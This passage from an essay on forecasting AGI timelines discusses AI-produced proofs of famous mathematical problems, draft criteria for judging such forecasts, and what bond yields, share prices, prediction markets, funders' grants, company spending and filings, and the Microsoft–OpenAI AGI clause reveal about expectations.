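Even experts with access disagree about how to handle such material. The Yang–Mills committee caused controversy by at first withholding the proof while checking it. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, so that readers get a proof together with an account of what it establishes. They accept that the group applying such a policy should not also set it.

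### Raising the bar after a success

A mathematician quoted in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) compared the Navier–Stokes result to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov. Both sides of an old argument about tests of intelligence can use this comparison. Enthusiasts complain that whenever AI passes such a test, sceptics say it never measured intelligence. Sceptics reply that they were right about chess, because Deep Blue couldn't do anything else.

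The sceptics are right that passing a test doesn't always show general intelligence. A test relies on a guess about what a task requires, and if a narrow machine passes it, the guess was wrong. People once thought chess was a sign of general intelligence, but it would be silly to keep treating it as one. Changing the test for future forecasts, however, doesn't change the result of an old one. Someone who said that AI would not solve a Millennium problem before 2050 was wrong, even if the theorem turns out to reveal little about AGI.

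A sceptic who raises the standard for AGI must also be consistent about evidence. Suppose Lena thinks that AI on the verge of general ability would have a 90% chance of proving a famous conjecture, and that narrower AI would have a 30% chance. If AI fails to prove it, she should divide her odds that AGI is close by seven, because she gave the narrower AI a 70% chance of failing and the near-general AI a 10% chance. If AI succeeds, she should multiply those odds by three (90% divided by 30%). Whatever numbers she chooses, she can't cite AI's failures in mathematics as evidence that AGI is far off and then dismiss its successes as irrelevant.

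A new bar is more convincing if the reason for it can be used to make predictions. If Lena now says that mathematics was easier for AI than people thought because computers can check proofs, she should expect similarly fast progress in other work that computers can check, such as programming, and slower progress in laboratory biology. If AI then advances just as fast in biology, her explanation has failed, and she shouldn't simply replace it with another.

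Enthusiasts also move thresholds, by lowering them. Calling the Yang–Mills result a solved Millennium problem ignores half the problem, and Weil, in his post, treated finding an existing solution as if it were producing one.

The Clay Mathematics Institute may have slightly changed its standard for accepting a proof. Its rules require "general acceptance" and do not mention understanding. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published two weeks after Alpöge's announcement, the institute called the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said that it had yet to reach "the required state of rigorous human understanding". This looks more like a clarification than an evasion. When the institute wrote the rules, mathematicians normally accepted a proof because some of them had understood it, so there was little need to mention understanding. With computer checking,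 they can accept a proof that none of them has understood. The institute would still help forecasters by saying what would count as understanding before it judges the next proof.

### Draft criteria

The following rules are for the forecast "an AI system will solve a major open problem in mathematics by 31 December 2028".

1. Before forecasting opens, ten mathematicians with no stake in an AI company publish a list of 20 problems that specialists have tried to solve for at least 20 years. Only these problems count.
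2. The list gives a formal statement of each problem, which two specialists in the subject have approved. A solution must prove or disprove that exact statement, and at least two independently written checkers must accept it.
3. Two specialists who took no part in the work spend 60 days looking for an earlier solution, with AI tools if they wish. If they find one, the result doesn't count.
4. The same specialists classify the work. It is "AI alone" if people supplied only the problem, the published literature and computing power. It is "joint" if people and AI each supplied an idea that the proof needs, and "assisted" if AI only searched, calculated or checked. Forecasters give a probability for each class. If the developer withholds the records of the work, the specialists can't choose "AI alone".
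5. A separate forecast covers general ability. The same system, with no further training, tries to match a recent result that it has not seen in each of five other fields, including at least two that need experiments. It passes if it succeeds in four. Outside researchers rerun its work and disregard its own account of how well it did.
6. The event's date is the day the full proof became public. The judges give a provisional verdict within 90 days and a final one after two years. They may change the first verdict only if somebody finds an error, an earlier solution or new evidence about who did the work.

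The Erdős claims would have failed the third rule. The Riemann proof would probably have counted as joint work, by Alpöge's own account. OpenAI would have had to open its records for the Navier–Stokes proof to count as the work of AI alone. The Yang–Mills proof would have counted only if the list had treated the theory's existence and its mass gap as separate problems. None of these results would have been relevant to the fifth rule, which needs a separate test.

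Writing the formal statements would take the most preparation. According to Xena, a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. The organisers could leave such problems off the list or have a panel of referees judge them, which would take longer.

The fourth rule would cause the most arguments, because specialists can disagree about which ideas a proof needs. They would also have to understand the proof first, and as of late November 2026 nobody had published a paper explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

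## What market prices say about AGI timelines

Investors gain or lose money every day as prices move, without waiting for a panel to settle a question. If prices reflect what investors expect from AI, they contain a forecast that can be studied without surveying anyone. Inferring a date from a price is difficult because it requires a theory of why people buy bonds or shares. Some economic theories predict that good news about AI raises bond yields, while others predict that the same news lowers them.

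### The argument from interest rates

Most of the debate is about real interest rates, the rates lenders earn after inflation. The US government sells inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields directly measure real rates over periods of up to 30 years.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real rates whether it turns out well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more. In its simplest form, the rule is:

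real rate = impatience + curvature × growth + yearly risk of death

Impatience is how much people prefer money now to money next year. Curvature is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, a person whose income doubles gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. With 1% impatience, a curvature of 1 and no added risk of death, the real interest rate is 3% when the economy grows by 2% a year and 11% when it grows by 10%. At 30% growth, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, the rate is 31%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add about two percentage points to any of these rates.

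The rule has some historical support, as higher inflation-linked yields have tended to come before faster growth in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada. But the data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent cases than points on the charts. There is no such record for extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on how individuals behave. For example, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

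### Why a likely AGI can leave yields low

A bond's yield depends only on what happens before the bond is repaid. Suppose investors are certain that AGI will arrive in 20 years and raise growth from 2% to 10%, so that the real rate will be 3% for 20 years and 11% afterwards. A ten-year bond still yields 3%, while a 30-year bond yields 5.7%, the average real rate over its life.

Uncertainty lowers the 30-year yield further. If investors give that AGI scenario a 50% chance, the yield is 4.1%, slightly less than halfway between its values without AGI and with certain AGI, because they value the bond's payment more if growth has stayed slow and they are poorer. At a 10% chance, the yield is 3.2%. Even if AGI made everyone infinitely rich, a 50% chance of it in 20 years could not raise the 30-year yield above 5.3%.

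Chow and colleagues calculated the effect for several timelines as of the end of 2022. In their model, transformative AI causes human extinction in 15% of cases and raises growth from 1.8% to 30% in the rest.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

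On the 45% timeline, raising the share of cases that end in extinction from 0% to 100% moves the predicted yield only from 5.8% to 6.3%. No one could therefore infer from a high yield whether investors expected abundance or disaster.

When they wrote, the 30-year real yield was 1.6%, and no real rate in their data had ever passed 5%. They concluded that markets were decisively rejecting timelines of under ten years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) went further, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. But a one-year rate covers only the next year, so it would be just as low if everyone expected AGI in 2040. The relevant figure is the paper's 30-year rate, which was also 1.6%.

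### Yields in 2026

Real yields are now much higher. The US ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year yield reached 3.02% in August and was about 2.95% in late September. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, calls the August level a generational rarity.

The table supports two very different readings of these figures. The 30-year yield has risen about 1.4 points since the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole rise, investors now give transformative AI roughly a 25% chance by 2043. But the model predicts a yield of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, and today's yield is only about 0.2 points higher, which suggests a chance below 5%. Chow and colleagues trust the differences between their model's predicted yields more than the levels. That favours the first reading, but only if AI caused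 the rise.

AI probably caused a small part of the rise in long-term yields. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, mostly through expected growth, and named inflation and government deficits as the main causes. A fifth of 1.4 points is about 0.3 points, which in the model corresponds to about a 6% chance of AGI by 2043. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Private Bank put more weight on AI, with its strategist Jacob Manoukian suggesting that yields may reflect an expected productivity boom.

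AI can also raise yields even if no one expects AGI, because the companies building data centres borrow heavily and compete with governments for savings. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to bond sales by these companies and governments.

The economist Robin Brooks attributes high long-term yields to deficits alone. In early November, AI shares fell sharply on worries about permits and regulation for data centres, but long-term yields hardly moved. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) argues that yields should have fallen too if the building boom had been holding them up. This is decent evidence against the view that AI companies' borrowing is keeping yields high, though a single week can't settle much. It is weaker evidence against the view that expected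 growth is keeping them high, since investors might think that permits will delay some data centres without changing their view of what AI will do by 2045.

Yields have also moved this much before for reasons that had little to do with AI. The 30-year real yield rose two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response.

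### Do investors think about AGI at all?

A commenter on the original post by Chow and colleagues doubted that traders had any estimate of the probability of transformative AI. Prices combine what traders think, so if nobody with much money has thought about AGI, prices contain no information about it. Another commenter noted that even at Jane Street, where many people follow AI debates, nobody makes multi-year bets on interest rates. An employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

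Chow and colleagues reply that ignoring AGI would be expensive. If long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, US government bonds alone are overpriced by about $1 trillion, which gives investors a strong incentive to investigate. The complaint has also become weaker since 2023, because banks now publish estimates of AI's effect on yields. However, those estimates concern productivity and borrowing, and a strategist can produce one without considering when AI will be able to do every job.

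A harder objection is that a correct bet on AGI may not be worth making. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that such a bet ties up money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings no longer matter. An investor who expects AGI soon would do better to spend more now, and one person's extra spending doesn't move interest rates.

That is right for someone who has to hold the bet until AGI arrives. But a trader can profit earlier, as soon as other investors change their minds and yields rise. In 2023 Chow and colleagues suggested betting against a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds. A 1.4-point rise in yields would cut the price of such a fund by about a quarter, so the bet has done well before costs, although yields may have risen because of deficits rather than expectations of AGI. The risk is that yields fall first, or that other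 investors take 15 years to change their minds.

### Faster growth without higher rates

Even attentive investors might not demand higher interest rates. In Maresca's model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, but the people who set the price of safe bonds mostly don't own such assets and may lose their wages, so they save more.

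Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that rich investors have more influence on prices, and that growth of 30% would benefit nearly everyone. Maresca's result depends on who buys safe bonds and how they fare, which nobody knows. His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found strong upward pressure on rates, because households would compete to build wealth before AI arrived.

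Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates, because people save in case things go badly. If AI raises expected growth from 2% to 3% but widens the typical error in that forecast from 2 percentage points to 15, the real rate falls from 2.98% to 2.88%, assuming the 1% impatience and curvature of 1 used above.

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that AI's effect on rates also depends on the kind of growth it brings. If AI only made existing goods cheaper, people would soon have enough of them and see little point in saving. But if it produced an expensive treatment that added 30 healthy years to a life, even rich people would want to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that a stream of such new goods could leave rates unchanged.

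The greatest uncertainty may be about how much growth AGI would bring. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), economists forecast annual growth of 3.5% if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. With a curvature of 1, even investors who were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 3.5% would add only 1.5 percentage points to the real rate they required. An investor who agreed with these economists could therefore expect AGI in 2030 and still accept a yield not far above today's.

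### Bond yields around model releases

Economists can look at how yields move when news about AI arrives, instead of interpreting their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) first did this for releases in 2023 and 2024. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

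They measured how US government bond yields changed from several weeks before each release to several weeks after, using a regression to separate releases that came close together. They repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often chance alone would produce changes as large.

Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The drop began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted about six weeks. It may have started early because some outsiders tried the models before the public did. After an adjustment for the number of bonds tested, such a result would occur by chance about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, but 13% of the time for a window of 30.

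Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases). Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and chance would produce such falls less than 1% of the time in the shorter window. Yields showed no significant change around the other 13. Dropping any one release left the pattern much the same, so it does not depend on the release of GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

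This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. In a simple version of their theory, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or see a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, each release would have had to cut expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. They find these figures surprisingly large. Over 30 releases, the cuts to the chance of an extreme outcome add up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%. That alone should have put real yields at 2.9% or more in late 2022, when they were about 1.6%.

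Other explanations fit good news better. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, or investors may have the fears described in Maresca's model. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue grows with the economy while much spending doesn't. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion. But Andrews and Farboodi found little consistent change in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if the debt had become safer.

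Björkegren (2025) followed up in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* by separating models that anyone can download from those that companies keep to themselves. Yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. Perhaps investors expect the gains from open models to be more widely shared, which would fit the explanations based on inequality, but there are few open releases to go on.

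The event studies are good evidence that investors notice AI news and react to it. They also weaken the case for reading low yields as disbelief in AGI, because if good news about AI lowers yields, a low yield could mean that investors take AGI seriously.

### Share prices

High valuations for AI companies don't by themselves show that investors expect AGI, because ordinary profits can justify them. For example, a company that sold 500 million office workers an AI assistant for $50 a month, without replacing any of them, would take in $300 billion a year. If it kept 30% of that as profit and investors paid 25 times its yearly profit, it would be worth $2.25 trillion.

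AGI could also lower share prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. Suppose a company will pay a $4 dividend next year, its dividends grow by 2% a year, and investors require a 6% return. Its share is worth $100, which is the dividend divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. If AGI raises dividend growth to 5% and nothing else changes, the share is worth $400. If AGI also raises the required return by three percentage points, to 9%, the share is still worth $100. The prospect of extinction, of a government taking the profits, or of a rival building AGI first would reduce its value.

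Comparing companies might reveal more than the overall level of the market. If investors expected AGI, shares in firms that own what it needs, such as chips, should outperform shares in firms whose services it would replace. But ordinary automation could also widen that gap. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or in shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA around the 30 releases. The November sell-off shows how far AI shares can fall over permits.

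### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus gives an explicit forecast date for general AI. In early December 2026, that date was April 2030. On an older Metaculus question, the probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 has been above 95% since autumn 2023.

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so their forecasts aren't market prices. Someone who thinks a forecast of 2030 is far too early can't profit by correcting it, and Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus forecasts to react more slowly than bond prices. Participation also varies by question. More than 1,900 people have forecast the general AI question, but only 144 had answered a question about when the world economy will grow by 30% in a year, which is closer to what interest rates are supposed to measure. Traders on Manifold bet only play money.

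If a real-money market paid no interest on stakes, its prices for long-term contracts could differ widely from traders' beliefs. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, traders all give that a 60% chance, and safe bonds pay about 5% a year. The contract is worth only 39 cents to them, because 39 cents in bonds would grow to 60 cents over nine years. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI doesn't arrive by then, is worth 26 cents. Any price for the first contract between 39 cents and 74 cents ($1 minus 26 cents) is therefore compatible with a 60% belief, because nobody gains by trading in that range. For a contract that ends in one year, the range is only 57 to 62 cents.

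Paying interest on stakes would fix this, but it would not fix the problem that money may be worth less to traders after AGI. If a trader expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much to him once AGI has made him rich, he should pay no more than 13 cents for a $1 contract that he thinks has a 60% chance of paying out. A contract on human extinction is worthless to its buyer at any probability, since nobody would be left to collect. The argument about interest rates uses the same reasoning, that people don't save for a future in which money is useless to them.

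Contracts on nearer and less dramatic events avoid most of these difficulties. A market on whether AI will reach a given benchmark score within six months ties up little money and pays out in a world much like today's. Chow and colleagues also suggest markets in long-term economic growth, such as government bonds whose payments depend on GDP. Prices in these markets would reflect expected growth with less interference from deficits and inflation, but they still would not reflect the risk of extinction.

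### Checking a survey against prices

Market prices can add the views of people who never answer surveys and who lose money when they are wrong. Forecasters can use prices to test an AGI date combined with a belief about economic growth, but can't get a date from prices alone.

The LEAP experts' overall forecast gives roughly a 27% chance of AGI by 2043. If AGI meant 30% growth or extinction, the table implies that investors who agreed with them would demand long-term real yields about 1.6 percentage points higher than without AI. That is close to the actual rise since 2022, though most of the rise probably has other causes. Investors who expected the same consequences but shared Metaculus's date of 2030 would demand yields more than ten points higher. Today's yields therefore suggest that the market doesn't expect both AGI by 2030 and explosive growth soon afterwards, unless Maresca is right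 about who buys safe bonds. They fit easily with a market that expects AGI by 2030 followed by the 3.5% growth that economists forecast.

A survey could make this check for each respondent by asking both when AGI will arrive and how fast the economy will grow afterwards. If someone's answers imply a real yield of 12%, the organiser can point out that the market yield is 3% and ask what explains the gap. The respondent might say that investors haven't noticed that AGI is coming, that the gains will go to a few people, or that bonds are a bad guide to the future, and might also change one of the answers.

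## How funders and companies act on forecasts

A timeline should change a funder's decision when the options produce results at different times. Suppose a foundation wants more AI safety researchers at work before AGI arrives and can afford one of two projects. The first retrains 100 engineers in two years. The second sets up university departments that will produce 250 equally good researchers, but only after ten years. Researchers who finish after AGI arrives don't count toward the foundation's goal.

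If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and the yearly chance stays the same, there is a 91% chance it won't have arrived after two years and a 64% chance it won't have arrived after ten. If the five-year chance is 60%, those figures fall to 69% and 16%.

| Chance of AGI within five years | Retraining: researchers ready in time, on average | Departments: researchers ready in time, on average |
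|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91 | 160 |
| 60% | 69 | 40 |

The foundation should therefore build departments if it expects the longer timeline and retrain engineers if it expects the shorter one. If it is unsure, it should choose retraining only when it thinks the shorter timeline is more than about 70% likely.

The value of work finished after AGI matters as much as the date AGI arrives. If researchers who finished after AGI were still half as useful, the departments would be the better option even on the shorter timeline, by 145 to 85. A funder therefore also has to judge what its money could still achieve after AGI, which it can't learn from a timeline.

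### How Open Philanthropy has used timelines

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has both produced timelines and acted on them. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led it, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10% and used this to argue for making AI a priority. A 10% chance was enough for his argument because the change would be so large. Cotra wrote her 2020 report on biological anchors and Davidson developed his Full Takeoff Model while on its staff.

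Shorter timelines have since led Coefficient Giving to commit more money, and faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by the head of those programmes, reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The first reason it gives is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The programme head's own timelines shortened because of AI's progress, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the tools.

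Timelines can explain only part of this growth. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready for their money. It is giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare as well.

It has also changed how it makes grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and one grant of $10 million went through 12 days after the first conversation. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others plan for several possible timelines. The head of the programmes thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer.

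According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, shorter timelines led a funder's staff to spend more effort designing new organisations and finding people to run them. This work takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so they closed one of their open calls for proposals. Their timelines therefore affected who could apply for funding as well as how much was available.

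### Whether a funder's views shape its grantees' forecasts

Some of the money goes to people who make or inform forecasts. Coefficient Giving is renewing its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than twice what it gave in the previous four years. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist is the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. A funder that cites short timelines as a reason to give more is paying groups whose work informs those timelines. These groups have a financial interest in AGI seeming close, since a funder that expected it in 2080 would probably give them less.

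Grantees would also struggle to replace Coefficient Giving's money. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote that some grantees were looking for other funders but that other money was scarcer. The organisation also advises dozens of other donors, so some of that funding may depend on its judgement too.

A funder can influence forecasts without telling anyone what to write. If it thinks AGI is close, it tends to support groups that consider the question urgent, and those groups tend to hire people who agree. The funder then reads their work and becomes more confident. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the effective altruism movement, told Scientific American that more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for AI and its regulation. Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who declined the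 AI Impacts survey, wanted funders to pay for careful studies of each risk and benefit instead of more guesses.

Some evidence suggests that researchers are not under strong pressure to agree with their funders. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded one of the first prizes in its essay contest on AI's timing and risks to the original post by Chow and colleagues, which argued that market prices did not reflect an expectation of AGI within decades. Epoch AI, while funded by Open Philanthropy, published a finding that people who expected AI early were no better at forecasting benchmarks. But nobody can count the studies that researchers did not propose because they expected no grant.

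Comparing forecasts made before and after a grant would help show whether funding changes grantees' forecasts or the funder mainly selects people who already agree with it. If it is mainly selection, grantees' dates should differ from those of unfunded groups but barely move after the grant.

### What the spending implies

Companies are acting on a far larger scale. According to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

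Like high share prices, this spending doesn't require a belief in AGI. A 10% yearly return on $3 trillion is $300 billion, which the companies could earn by selling a billion subscriptions at $1,000 a year and keeping 30% as profit.

The same is true of Anthropic, whose commitments are larger relative to its size. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that it has promised to spend $750 billion on computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the figure at roughly $800 billion and third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. If Anthropic paid $750 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe $75 billion a year, slightly more than its present revenue. It needs a lot of growth to afford that, but its revenue had just risen 45% in three months, and two more quarters at that rate would double it.

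The risk is in the timing. Anthropic warned investors that it had underestimated its computing needs before, and that overestimating them would leave it paying for idle machines. Mills reports that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use quickly.

A forecast that predicts the right outcome too early is more dangerous to a company that has borrowed money to act on it. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 6% to build data centres, and customers arrive three years later than expected. It owes $18 billion in interest before it earns anything, and by then its chips are three years old.

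The Bank of England raised this kind of concern in its *Financial Stability Report* in November 2026. According to Reuters, it warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble in one company more likely to spread.

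Microsoft has a circular arrangement with OpenAI, which is both its investment and its customer. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. If OpenAI's sales disappoint, Microsoft could lose revenue and investment value at the same time. Microsoft's spending on data centres and OpenAI's contract partly depend on the same forecast of demand for OpenAI's products, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence about AI.

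### What companies tell investors

Executives can talk freely about AGI in interviews, but a company that sells shares to the public can be sued over what it writes in the offering document. Reuters explains in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) that US law requires a list of risks, which also helps protect the company from liability. Lawyers therefore have reason to include every danger and leave out promises.

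The difference is clear at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Musk called AI data centres in space a "no-brainer", while the company told investors that they might never be commercially viable. SpaceX also presented AI as a $26.5 trillion market, 93% of its total opportunity, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). But SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) cautions investors against relying too much on estimates of market size. Musk had predicted AGI by the end of 2026. The filing's glossary does not define AGI, although it defines a "Kardashev Type II" civilisation as one that uses all the energy of its star.

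Other companies have presented AI's future as a mission, which can attract investors without giving them a date to check. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that when OpenAI filed for a share offering in June 2026, Sam Altman published a post arguing that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments.

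In its much starker October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page document. Anthropic also told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research.

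Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays the danger down. Both reactions are reasonable. The filing's warnings go far beyond an ordinary company's, but saying that AI could destroy humanity is weaker than putting the chance at 10% to 25%, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has done publicly.

Companies have a legal incentive to issue warnings, so their warnings are weak evidence of what they expect. A company's business plan is more informative. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's plan centres on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. But that is a claim about what Anthropic must achieve to compete, not a forecast of when it will succeed.

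### The AGI clause

For years, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI included a clause that limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through several versions.

| Date | How the companies would decide that AGI existed | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test | OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" |
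| 2023 agreement, reported in 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Payments, exclusivity and some research rights |
| April 2026 | No longer needed | Nothing: payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 |

Under the October 2025 version of the agreement, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft if the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would otherwise end in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI.

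OpenAI would therefore have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. If the shared revenue came to $10 billion a year, for example, a verdict three years earlier would have been worth $30 billion to OpenAI. The panel would have faced the same problems as forecasters who have to decide whether AGI has arrived, while the two companies pressed it for opposite answers.

The panel never had to decide. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged, but on 27 April they announced new terms. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison concludes from this wording that the clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

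The new terms between Microsoft and OpenAI don't show when either company expected AGI, because too much changed at once. A fixed end date helps Microsoft if a panel would have verified AGI before 2030 and helps OpenAI if the verdict would have come later, which on its own could suggest that Microsoft expected AGI early. But Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI became free to sell through any cloud provider. It is safer to conclude that both companies preferred a fixed date to an argument about AGI.

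### Forecasts that change the date

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AGI can affect when the event happens. If investors believe a forecast that AGI is close, they may pay for the computing power that brings it closer.

A simple calculation shows how much sooner AGI might arrive if a forecast attracts investment. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, the combined measure of hardware and algorithms, and that effective compute grows threefold a year. AGI is then 6.3 years away. If investors doubled effective compute once, without changing its later growth rate, AGI would arrive about seven and a half months sooner. If they instead raised the growth rate to fourfold a year, it would arrive about 16 months sooner. But if AGI needs something that money can't quickly buy, such as a new idea, the forecast may attract heavy investment and still be wrong.

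People who want to make AI safer can also speed up its development. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, partly to influence its approach to safety. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* wrote that the grant looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Some critics within the AI safety movement argue more broadly that its members accelerated AI by helping to build companies that were supposed to develop it carefully.

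A forecast can also lead people to delay AGI. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees have now signed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate pause. It argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so the world needs a way to do it together. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to make the possible need for coordination widely known, and wanted companies to start designing it without waiting for the government.

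By September, Altman and Musk had both backed Amodei's call to slow down, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). OpenAI also ruled out selling shares to the public that year. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did.

A month later, Anthropic took a small step alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on 30 November that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, and the decision doesn't bind Anthropic's rivals. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two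 to three days.

So far, forecasts have probably done more to bring AGI closer than to delay it. Even if they account for only a small part of the investment in AI, that part could easily speed up AGI by more than a few days. An international agreement could reverse this, but the signatories were asking for the tools that such an agreement would need.

A single published probability is ambiguous when publishing it can change the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance without a pause in AI development and a 20% chance with one, and puts the chance of a pause at 10%. The overall forecast is 56%. If publishing that figure alarms governments and raises the chance of a pause to 40%, the overall chance falls to 44%. Publishing both conditional forecasts and the chance of a pause avoids this ambiguity. If governments then pause development and AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, that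 won't show that the warning was wrong.

### Is spending evidence of belief?

Critics of short timelines say that the people who promise AGI soon often profit from saying so. Defenders reply that companies spending hundreds of billions on data centres must believe what they say.

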